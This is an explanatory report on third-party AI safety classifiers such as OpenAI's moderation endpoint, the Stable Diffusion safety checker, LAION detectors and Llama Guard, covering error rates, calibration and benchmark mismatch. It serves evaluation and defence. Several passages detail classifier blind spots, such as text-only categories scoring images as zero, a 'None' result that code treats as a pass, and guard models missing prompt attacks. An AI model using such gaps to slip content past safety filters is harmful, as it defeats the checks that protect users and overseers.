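# Third-party safety classifiers in AI systems: how they fail unnoticed and how to validate them

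## What is a third-party safety classifier, and where is it used?

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether a piece of content, such as a prompt, a chatbot's reply or an image, breaks a safety rule. Many AI products rely on a third-party safety classifier, which is one made by another organisation. The organisation that builds or publishes the classifier is the supplier, and the organisation that puts it into its own product or process is the deployer.

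In image generation, safety checks can run both before and after the image is made. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a painting of a battlefield. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first compares the request with the company's content policy and refuses it if it finds a violation. If the request passes, a second model checks the text and any picture the user has uploaded. The generator makes the painting only if they pass this check too. The second model then checks the finished image, and the user gets either the painting or a refusal.

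OpenAI tested this arrangement on prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. In the violence and gore category, one of the product's two generators made a harmless image 83.1% of the time, the checks stopped the attempt 16.3% of the time, and an unsafe image got through 0.64% of the time. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic.

OpenAI built these checks itself. A small company with a greeting-card app usually can't build its own, so it uses a supplier's classifier in the same place.

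### Four places to put a borrowed classifier

The earliest use of a safety classifier is to filter training data, before the generator exists. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), LAION, which publishes enormous collections of captioned web images, uses two image classifiers, Q16 and NSFW Detector, to report unsafe pictures in its datasets. ("NSFW" means "not safe for work" and refers mainly to sexual content, but sometimes also to violent or shocking content.) *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* compared more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children in training data, which a developer might remove so that a generator can't learn to combine children with sexual content. The best method found 94% of them, but in a dataset of billions of images, the 6% it missed would be millions of pictures.

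Once a product is running, a classifier can screen what users submit. Large companies also use third-party classifiers for this. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes running a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, on uploaded content to find previously uncatalogued child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

A classifier can also screen the system's output. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, comes with a filter that checks each generated picture and withholds it if it looks sexual.

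Lastly, researchers and developers use classifiers to grade systems in tests, a use that is easy to forget because it blocks nothing. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) measured how far a modified Stable Diffusion reduced inappropriate images by generating ten images for each test prompt and running them through Q16 and NudeNet, a nudity detector. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. Classifier errors in such tests change the published results, which other people then rely on when they choose a generator. OpenAI's 0.64% figure also depends on automated labels, which OpenAI warns may contain errors.

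### Three ways to borrow one

A deployer can send its content to a hosted service, such as OpenAI's free moderation endpoint. The endpoint accepts text and images and returns an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. The deployer has no direct access to the model and must learn about it from documents such as OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which describes the training data in general terms (public information, partners' data, and material from users and human trainers) and reports tests that OpenAI ran in September 2024.

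Once it has the scores, the deployer decides whether to block the item, send it to a human, or do nothing. It can't change the classifier's harm taxonomy, which is the set of categories and their definitions. It has some control over which version it uses, because OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists both a dated snapshot, which is fixed, and an alias ending in "latest", whose underlying model can change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and tells developers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration.

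Some suppliers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a well-known example. It is a guard model, meaning a language model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The deployer runs the model on its own machines, so it needn't send content elsewhere, and the version doesn't change until the deployer replaces it. The deployer can also retrain the model. But it can't tell from the weights alone which examples the supplier trained on or who labelled them, so it still depends on the supplier's documentation for that.

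With some downloadable models, the deployer writes the rules. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which OpenAI gave the model several written policies at once, at the time of use, and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right.

The third way to borrow a safety classifier is to install other software that includes one. A deployer that sets up an image generator may get a bundled classifier without ever making a decision about it. The Stable Diffusion safety checker reached many products this way, through Diffusers, a software library from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documentation, which covers a variant the company no longer maintains, the software requires the checker by default and returns true or false for each image. A copy of the checker's code on Hugging Face shows that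 if the result is true, the software replaces the image with a black one and logs a warning.

Deployers can see very little of this classifier's reasoning. They get a verdict without a score, and the blocked concepts are "intentionally hidden" to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*. Qu and colleagues nonetheless report 20 concepts, including "nude", "sex" and "porn". Many fields in the checker's documentation, Ozoani's *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, read "More information needed".

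Anyone willing to edit the code can change the checker, but most deployers only choose whether to turn it on or off, and sometimes an intermediary has already made that choice. Replicate, which runs image models for customers, explains on its *Safety checking* page that it turns on a bundled checker for images made through its website. Customers who connect their own software can turn the checker off, because it sometimes flags safe images.

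### Why deployers borrow

The obvious reasons to use a third-party classifier are cost and speed. A free hosted service takes an afternoon to connect, while training a classifier requires labelled examples, which are scarce for unsafe content. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive labelled collection of unsafe images, so they made one. Three of them labelled 12,932 images by hand, discarded 2,786 that they couldn't judge, and found 4,048 unsafe images in 11 categories among the rest. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

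A dedicated classifier may need several times that number. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports OpenAI's caution that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex or nuanced risks. A company about to launch its first product has no traffic to label, so it can't easily collect that many examples alone.

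Possessing or creating CSAM is illegal in the United States, so an ordinary company can't assemble a training set, or even a test set, for a CSAM classifier. OpenAI points out that the law also rules out using CSAM to stress-test a model, even in simulated form. Suppliers need a special arrangement to get the data. OpenAI released its own CSAM image classifier in November 2026. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the company trained and evaluated it on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives reports of such material.

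Before that release, François, Mitchell and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen CSAM in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (2026). They add that a safety engineer choosing among them typically can't find out whether a model was trained on confirmed abuse images or combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, though the two designs miss different things. Price has also been a barrier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes free safety software and has connected OpenAI's classifier to it, notes that OpenAI offers the classifier for free but requires applicants to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

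### The two errors and how to count them

A classifier can pass something unsafe, which is a miss, or flag something safe, which is a false positive. Every measure in common use is a way of counting these two errors against the correct decisions. Take an invented example in which a classifier checks 10,000 images, 200 of them unsafe:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 160 | 40 | 200 |
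| Safe | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are unsafe: 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 160 out of 200, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the rest of the unsafe items: 40 out of 200, or 20%. Recall and miss rate always add up to 100%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier wrongly flags: 98 out of 9,800, or 1%.
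- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 160 out of 258, or 62%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.70.

The 1% false-positive rate and the 62% precision both come from the same 98 safe images wrongly flagged. They look different because safe images vastly outnumber unsafe ones, and precision would fall further if unsafe images were rarer. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 98%, and this one scores 98.6%.

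Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which content is flagged. OpenAI gives the example of a still from a war film that gets a violence score above 0.8. A deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. A deployer that wants to allow war films might set the threshold at 0.95, but would then also miss some violent pictures it wanted to catch. Raising the threshold never produces more false positives or fewer misses.

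Suppliers often publish performance figures that average over different thresholds. For each category of text, OpenAI reports one number that summarises precision across all levels of recall, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A deployer can tell from these figures that the model handles sexual text better than threats, but not how many threats the model will miss at the threshold the deployer has set.

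### Why the failures stay hidden

The deployer in the invented example has only the bottom row of the table, which shows 258 images flagged and 9,742 passed. If its staff review the flagged images, they can separate the 160 correct flags from the 98 mistaken ones and calculate the precision. The 40 misses are among the 9,742 passed images, which nobody had a reason to open. A reviewer checking those at random would go through about 240 images, on average, for each miss found.

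Companies generally have people review only the content that a classifier has flagged. At OpenAI, for example, human experts look at possible child abuse content only after a classifier flags it. This protects users' privacy and limits what reviewers have to see, but it also means that there is no record of what the classifier misses. A miss comes to light if a user, a journalist or the police happen to find it.

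If flags drop by a third in a month, the count alone doesn't show whether users are behaving better or the classifier is getting worse. National figures have the same problem. ROOST cautions that numbers from child-safety hotlines reflect rates of detection and reporting, and that they may rise with better tools even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

When a classifier produces a false positive, the user at least sees that something was blocked, but they probably won't complain. If the Stable Diffusion checker blocks a picture, for example, the user gets a black square. They never see the picture, so they can't tell whether the block was a mistake, and the warning in the code on Hugging Face reads "Try again with a different prompt and/or seed" (the seed is the random starting point of the image). Trying again takes seconds, whereas writing to the company takes longer and may be embarrassing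 when a machine has just labelled the picture as possible pornography.

A classifier can also fail by never checking the content. Seven of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a deployer submits an image by itself, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for all seven. A photograph of a racist banner would get a 0 for hate, which on a dashboard looks the same as a confident verdict of "safe". OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says that the endpoint is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection, but a deployer has to have read that page to know. The Safe Stable Diffusion software has a similar problem. According to Hugging Face, it returns "None" when it could not perform the check. A simple if-statement in Python treats "None" the same as "False", so a careless deployer's code would release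 the image.

A deployer could catch most of this by running the classifier on a few hundred correctly labelled items. Often it has none, because a lack of labelled data was one of its reasons for using a third-party classifier, and it can't lawfully collect CSAM. François and colleagues write that, in their experience, organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them.

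## How does a safety classifier reach its verdict?

A deployer with no test data can try to judge a classifier by examining how it works, but how much they can see depends on its design. Most third-party classifiers available to deployers use one of five designs. Three convert images into numbers and compare a score with a threshold. The other two use language models, which are given the content along with a written list of what is forbidden.

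### An image network trained end to end

The oldest design is an image network that a developer trains as a whole to classify pictures. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined one that uses InceptionV3, a network architecture from Google. The software first resizes the picture to 299 by 299 pixels. The network's early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into textures and shapes. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for each of five classes: "porn", "hentai" (sexually explicit anime), "sexy", "drawings" and "neutral". Leu and colleagues counted a picture as NSFW if its "porn" score was above 0.7.

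This rule ignores the other four scores. Suppose the network gives an explicit cartoon 0.55 for "hentai" and 0.40 for "porn". The picture passes even though the two pornographic classes total 0.95. A deployer that knew about the rule could fix this by adding the two scores, but a product that returns only "safe" or "NSFW" doesn't reveal the rule.

The network itself is harder to examine. In training, the developer feeds in labelled pictures and keeps adjusting the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. The trained network has millions of weights, and a deployer can't pick out the ones that represent nudity. Leu and colleagues mapped the pixels that contributed most to wrong flags. Such a map can show that a woman's face contributed to a flag, but not why it did.

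The training data would be a better guide to what the network has learned, but the developer of the InceptionV3 model collected the pictures with a scraper for NSFW images and didn't specify how many were used for training. Qu and colleagues report that NudeNet, a nudity detector that uses the same type of network, was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labeled pictures. It may therefore have learned the labeling software's mistakes.

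### A small network on top of CLIP

Training a whole network takes a lot of labelled pictures. Developers need fewer if they start with a model that already turns any picture into a useful numerical description, and train only a small network to classify that description. They usually start with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. In the version that many NSFW classifiers use, the list has 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map with 768 dimensions instead of two. Pictures with similar content get similar coordinates. Both encoders use the same map, so a picture of a dog also gets coordinates close to those of the words "a photo of a dog".

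Radford, Kim and colleagues did this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), using 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. They trained the model on batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows about a billion combinations of picture and caption, of which only 32,768 are correct. Training pulled the embeddings of the correct combinations together and pushed the rest apart. The team had first tried to make the model predict the words in each caption, but matching whole captions made training about four times as efficient.

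CLIP's embeddings get most of their information about sex or violence from the words that people on the internet happened to put next to pictures, and nobody had to label those pictures as safe or unsafe.

LAION's NSFW Detector uses CLIP's image encoder to turn a picture into an embedding, then uses a three-layer network to turn the embedding into a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (NSFW). LAION trained only the three-layer network, on about 242,000 images. Qu and colleagues describe a classifier of the same type, MultiHeaded, that covers five categories of unsafe image after training on just 800 examples.

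Deployers also get the detector through other companies' software. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a tool for cleaning up image datasets, downloads the detector's weights from LAION. A company that uses the tool therefore depends on NVIDIA for the software, LAION for the small network and OpenAI for CLIP.

The small network receives only the 768 numbers, never the picture. If CLIP gives almost the same numbers to a medical photograph and a pornographic one, the small network will give them almost the same score, and retraining it is unlikely to help much. A deployer can't easily predict where this will happen, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes. It is also unclear where the small network's own training data came from. Leu and colleagues trace it to LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images, but couldn't find out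 how LAION chose the subset. Qu and colleagues trace it to LAION-400M, an earlier and much smaller collection.

### Comparison with stored concepts

The Stable Diffusion safety checker also uses CLIP's image encoder, but it has no trained network on top. Its developers turned a list of forbidden concepts into text embeddings and stored them. When Stable Diffusion generates a picture, the checker calculates the picture's embedding and measures how close it is to each stored embedding.

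The measure is cosine similarity, which is also what CLIP's training raised for right combinations and lowered for wrong ones. For two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* is the first number of *a* times the first number of *b*, plus the second times the second, and so on. The length of *a*, written |*a*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

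In an invented example with three numbers instead of 768, the picture's embedding is (1, 2, 2) and the concept's is (6, −3, 2).

- *a* · *b* = (1 × 6) + (2 × −3) + (2 × 2) = 4
- |*a*| = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3
- |*b*| = √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7
- cos(*a*, *b*) = 4 ÷ (3 × 7) ≈ 0.190

Each concept has its own threshold, which the checker subtracts from the similarity. If the threshold here is 0.195, the result is −0.005 and the picture passes. Anything above zero, for any concept, blocks the picture. (The code on Hugging Face has a function named "cosine_distance" for this, which is confusing, because a higher value means that the two are closer.)

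In their audits, Leu and colleagues count 17 concepts and Qu and colleagues count 20. The code contains 17 concepts that can block a picture and another three under the name "special care", so Qu and colleagues probably counted all 20. Neither audit mentions the split, but Qu and colleagues took their list from a settings file in one of LAION's repositories, and that file may not have separated the two kinds. A match with a "special care" concept does not block a picture by itself. It makes the checker add 0.01 to the picture's result for each of the 17 other concepts. In the example above, this would turn −0.005 into 0.005, and the checker would block the picture.

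This should be the easiest of the image designs to inspect, because the whole rule is a short list of concepts and thresholds, but the supplier published the concepts only as embeddings, which nobody can read as words. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes getting a black square while trying to make a picture involving dolphins. Boykis could conclude only that the picture's embedding had come too close to one of the 17 concepts. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Stöckl generated ten pictures for each of 26,204 nouns, using their dictionary definitions as prompts, and the checker blacked out 4,620 of the 262,040 pictures, or 1.76%. The blacked-out pictures included some for "system clock".

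A deployer willing to edit the code could learn a little more by logging the numbers the checker calculates for every concept before it reduces them all to true or false. The deployer would then know, for example, that concept 7 had exceeded its threshold by 0.004, but not what concept 7 is or why its threshold has that value. Ozoani's model card doesn't name the developer, so there is no obvious person to ask.

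A published list of words wouldn't always help. Q16, the other classifier that LAION uses, compares each picture with two embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for negative ones. According to Qu and colleagues, its developers started from ordinary sentences like "This image is negative" and then adjusted the embeddings to fit 2,941 labelled images. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to the original sentences, and may not correspond to any sentence.

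### Guard models

A guard model receives the content inside a written prompt and replies in text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known series. A Llama Guard prompt has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's reply, a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and the answer format. The model then generates "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

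In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning. One model can judge both messages because the instruction specifies which one to judge.

The current version is Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* dates it to April 2025, and Meta still listed it on its developer site in August 2026. Its 14 categories range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. It accepts images only together with text, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that it doesn't support images made by generative AI. The greeting-card company from earlier could therefore use it to check what customers type, but not the finished cards.

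Guard models also produce a score, although it isn't part of the reply. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the original Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same method for the third version, with a threshold applied to the score.

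The model will normally write "safe" whether the probability of "unsafe" is 0.35 or 0.0001. A deployer who reads only the text can't tell a borderline case from a clear one, and in effect accepts a threshold of about 0.5 without choosing it. Some software for running Llama Guard returns only the verdict and the categories, so the deployer may not realise that a probability was available.

This score covers all the categories together. To get a separate score for each category, Inan and colleagues ran the model once per category, with only that category in the prompt. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, so this method would take 14 runs per message.

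Since the categories are part of the prompt, the deployer can delete or rewrite them, and often needs to. One of Llama Guard 4's default categories is specialised financial, medical or legal advice, so a health app that kept the default list might have much of its normal output flagged. Inan and colleagues trained the first version of Llama Guard to apply only the categories listed in the prompt. They took unsafe examples, removed the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to "safe".

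The deployer can't see how far the model follows the text in the prompt and how far it follows the definitions it learned in training. Under Meta's original rule on self-harm, if a person expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counted as unsafe, "even if entirely supportive". A deployer that shortens the entry to "Self-Harm", or writes a more lenient definition, can't be sure whether the model still applies the old rule. The training examples were also spread very unevenly across categories. Of the 13,997 prompts that Meta's team labelled for the first version, 3,915 were about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm, and the team used a quarter of the total for testing.

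Guard models from other suppliers use different output formats. Google's ShieldGemma is prompted with a question about whether the content violates a policy, and its score is calculated from the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, and the deployer decides whether to block content in that category.

### Models that read the deployer's own policy

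Llama Guard comes with a harm taxonomy that the deployer can change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, the deployer writes a policy stating what is allowed and what isn't, and sends it to the model with the text to be judged. The model generates a chain of thought that works through the policy in ordinary language, then gives its label. The deployer can change the rules by editing the policy, without new training examples.

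The deployer knows the rules and can read the model's reasoning, but that reasoning isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) cautions that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the deployer supplied. A sensible explanation is therefore some evidence that the label is right, but it doesn't prove that the model applied the rule as written.

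The model also gets many cases wrong when it applies several policies at once. In OpenAI's all-or-nothing test, the larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% overall if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so a deployer can't calculate the accuracy on each one. On ToxicChat, a public set of real questions to a chatbot, the two versions had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.80 with a single short prompt.

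The reasoning also takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content to send to Safety Reasoner, a similar internal model. Safety Reasoner never evaluates content that those classifiers don't select.

Gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text. To classify images, a deployer can give its policy to a general vision-language model, which takes an image and a written instruction together. Qu and colleagues tried this with three such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V. They were concerned that the models would keep applying their own idea of "unsafe" even when given a definition, so one of their prompts began by telling the model to forget that idea. The models also sometimes answered in long sentences instead of a single word, so the team had to train another language model to sort the answers into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain", which added another classifier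 that could make mistakes.

### Scores, flags and who sets the threshold

A hosted service could use any of these designs, and the deployer can't tell which from the response. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns flags and scores, and reports whether the text or the image triggered each category. OpenAI chooses the thresholds for the flags and doesn't include them in its information for developers. A deployer accepts those thresholds if it acts on the flags, and has to choose its own if it acts on the scores.

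Elsewhere, the threshold may belong to the supplier, to the deployer or to nobody in particular:

| Classifier | What the deployer gets | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 NSFW model | Five scores | Whoever writes the rule that reads them |
| LAION's NSFW Detector | One score | The deployer, or the maker of the software around it |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | True or false | The supplier, separately for each concept |
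| Llama Guard 4 | A verdict in words, and a probability if the software exposes it | The deployer, if it reads the probability; otherwise about 0.5 by default |
| Gpt-oss-safeguard | A label and the reasoning | Nobody; the wording of the policy does the same job |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Flags and scores | OpenAI for the flags, the deployer for the scores |

A deployer that wants one decision from many category scores has to combine them. Inan and colleagues took the highest category score, so an item counts as unsafe if any category is above the threshold. The method is simple, but false positives add up. If a service has 13 categories that each wrongly flag 0.5% of safe items, and the errors are independent, about 6.3% of safe items will get at least one wrong flag. A deployer can reduce this by ignoring categories that don't matter to its product.

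A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the content is unsafe only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the real frequency of unsafe content. None of the five designs guarantees this. Cosine similarity isn't a probability, and the probability of the token "unsafe" measures how likely the model is to write that word. NVIDIA describes the output of LAION's detector as a probability, but advises users to review a sample of scores and set the threshold for their own use.

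## Does a published accuracy score hold on a deployer's own traffic?

Often it doesn't, even if the supplier measured it honestly. A published score describes how a classifier did on one collection of test items. The classifier may do worse for a deployer for four main reasons. Unsafe content is much rarer in real traffic than in most tests. The deployer's rules may not match the classifier's harm taxonomy. The classifier's scores may not match the real frequency of unsafe content. Results also vary so much between tests that a good result on one is weak evidence about another.

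### Unsafe content is rare

A benchmark is a standard set of labelled test items used to compare models. Most safety benchmarks contain a lot of unsafe content, because a test with only a few unsafe items couldn't measure recall. *Safety-Flag* (2026), for example, combines seven well-known benchmarks into one test balanced between items a classifier should flag and items it should pass.

Real traffic is mostly harmless. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined posts from the social network Bluesky. Two authors labelled every post by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled.

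A classifier can have the same recall and false-positive rate on both kinds of data and still have very different precision. Call the recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and the prevalence *p*. Out of all items, a share *r* × *p* is unsafe and flagged, and a share *f* × (1 − *p*) is safe and flagged. This gives:

precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.005), or about 99%, on a benchmark that is half unsafe. If it screens a million items and one in 1,000 is unsafe, it flags 900 of the 1,000 unsafe items and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, so its precision falls to about 8%.

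| Prevalence | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced benchmark) | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 2.7% (random Bluesky posts) | 71.4% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 |

The classifier is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, staff reviewing its flags would open about 12 items for each unsafe one they found. If the product blocked flagged items automatically, it would block about 11 safe items for each unsafe one.

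At that prevalence, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for even half its flags to be correct. Many benchmarks are too small to show whether its rate is that low. A classifier with an actual false-positive rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no false positives on a test with 100 safe items, in which case its supplier could honestly report a rate of zero.

A guard model can get a high F1 score by flagging everything if the test set is mostly attacks. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran guard models on several sets of prompt attacks, which are messages written to get a chatbot to break its rules. One set had 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.985. PromptGuard, a small model from Meta, scored 0.984, the highest of the ready-made models, and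 flagged all 100 harmless prompts. In traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, flagging everything would give an F1 score of 0.002.

### The classifier may have been built for different rules

The calculation above assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the classifier moves from the benchmark to the product. They won't if the deployer wants to block something the classifier was never meant to detect.

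Majhi and colleagues also tested Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small version of Meta's guard model. It correctly flagged none of the attacks, which gave it an F1 score of 0. They call this a taxonomy mismatch rather than a model failure, because Llama Guard 3's 14 categories of harmful content don't include attacks on a chatbot's instructions. They say most of the test prompts tried to change the chatbot's behaviour without containing anything harmful, so "safe" was the correct answer under Llama Guard's rules. A deployer who installed it to stop such attacks would still have no protection.

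Mismatch alone probably doesn't explain Llama Guard's score of exactly 0 on one of the test sets. That set includes prompts from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* uses as sources of ordinary unsafe content such as violence and hate speech. Llama Guard is meant to detect such content, so it should have flagged at least a few of those prompts. Majhi and colleagues rule out a parsing error, but a fault in the test set-up remains possible.

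A mismatch can also be partial. Google's ShieldGemma policy covers only four types of harm, and according to *Safety-Flag* it misses most of the harms in BeaverTails, a public set of questions and chatbot replies. Testers sometimes make a mismatch worse. When IBM compared its own guard model with ShieldGemma in *Granite Guardian* (2024), it gave ShieldGemma only the "Dangerous Content" policy in every test. IBM did this because its own model also used a single general definition of harm. But ShieldGemma was not told to look for hate speech, for example, so its results probably understate how well it would perform for a deployer who used all its policies.

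Even if the categories match, an average can hide large differences between them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) measured Llama Guard 3 8B on seven categories and found an average F1 score of 0.56, with individual categories ranging from 0.38 to 0.78. The stronger models all did well on physical harm and sexual content and worst on harmful advice and illicit acts. Much smaller models struggled with the same categories, so the paper attributes the difficulty to the category definitions rather than model size. If that is right, a deployer having trouble with one of those categories would gain more from a clearer definition than from a bigger model.

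A deployer's own rules can also make moderation less accurate than the classifier's published score. Bluesky applies fixed rules to scores from Hive, a company that sells moderation classifiers. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found harmful posts that had scored just below Bluesky's thresholds. It also found harmful posts with near-perfect scores in categories for which Bluesky had no rule, so the automated system did nothing. The posts in this second group would still count as successes in an accuracy figure for Hive's classifier.

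Benchmarks also simplify the rules. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing tests assume that an item breaks only one rule and that the rules are the same everywhere and never change. A real post can be both a threat and a slur, and a platform can change its policy from one month to the next.

### A score of 0.9 may not mean 90%

Many deployers want to use the score the classifier gives each input. They might block everything above 0.95, send anything between 0.5 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and pass the rest. This works well only if the classifier is well calibrated.

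The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the classifier's decisions into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. For each bin, the tester compares the average confidence with the share of decisions that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> ÷ *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

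Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of decisions in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 decisions. In 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, but only 51 (85%) are right, a gap of 10 percentage points. In the other 40 its confidence averages 60%, and 24 (60%) are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured the ECE of 13 guard models on seven public test sets. They propose one of the 13, LLaDA-Guard, as a rival to the others, and it came out best. They had less reason to favour any of the existing models over another. The table gives results for some of them, in percentage points:

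| Guard model | Average ECE | Best test set | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 | 26.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8 | 2.5 | 29.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 2.5 | 21.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 26.9 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B (the authors' own) | 8.8 | 1.9 | 16.0 |

Calibration error varies much more between test sets than between models. Every model in the table is well calibrated on some test sets and badly calibrated on others, so a deployer can't assume from a low average that a model will be well calibrated on its own traffic. Newer versions aren't necessarily better. Llama Guard 4 has a higher average ECE than Llama Guard 3, and its negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, is about 3.6 times as large.

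A badly calibrated model can still rank content well. On SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot replies, ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that averages precision over all thresholds, but its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.26. It mostly ranked unsafe replies above safe ones but gave many of the unsafe replies scores below 0.5. A deployer could recover much of the lost performance by using its own data to choose a threshold.

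Prevalence also affects calibration. Suppose half the items in a benchmark are unsafe, and 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 are unsafe. If the deployer's traffic differs only in prevalence, with one item in 1,000 unsafe, about 0.2% of the items with that score will be unsafe.

### Different tests, different winners

Lek and colleagues also compared F1 scores on six of the test sets, and four models each came first on at least one. Llama Guard 3 ranked first of 13 models on OpenAI's moderation set and ninth on ToxicChat. A deployer who had seen only one of those results would judge the model very differently depending on which one it was.

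The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* treats recall, the share of unsafe content a model catches, as the critical measure. Qwen3Guard 4B did best, with a recall of 83.97%, while some larger models, including the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, missed up to 75% of unsafe content. Lek and colleagues tested how often models wrongly flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Qwen3Guard 4B flagged about 24% of them, and Llama Guard 4 about 7%. A children's app might therefore prefer Qwen3Guard 4B, while a crime-fiction site might prefer Llama Guard 4.

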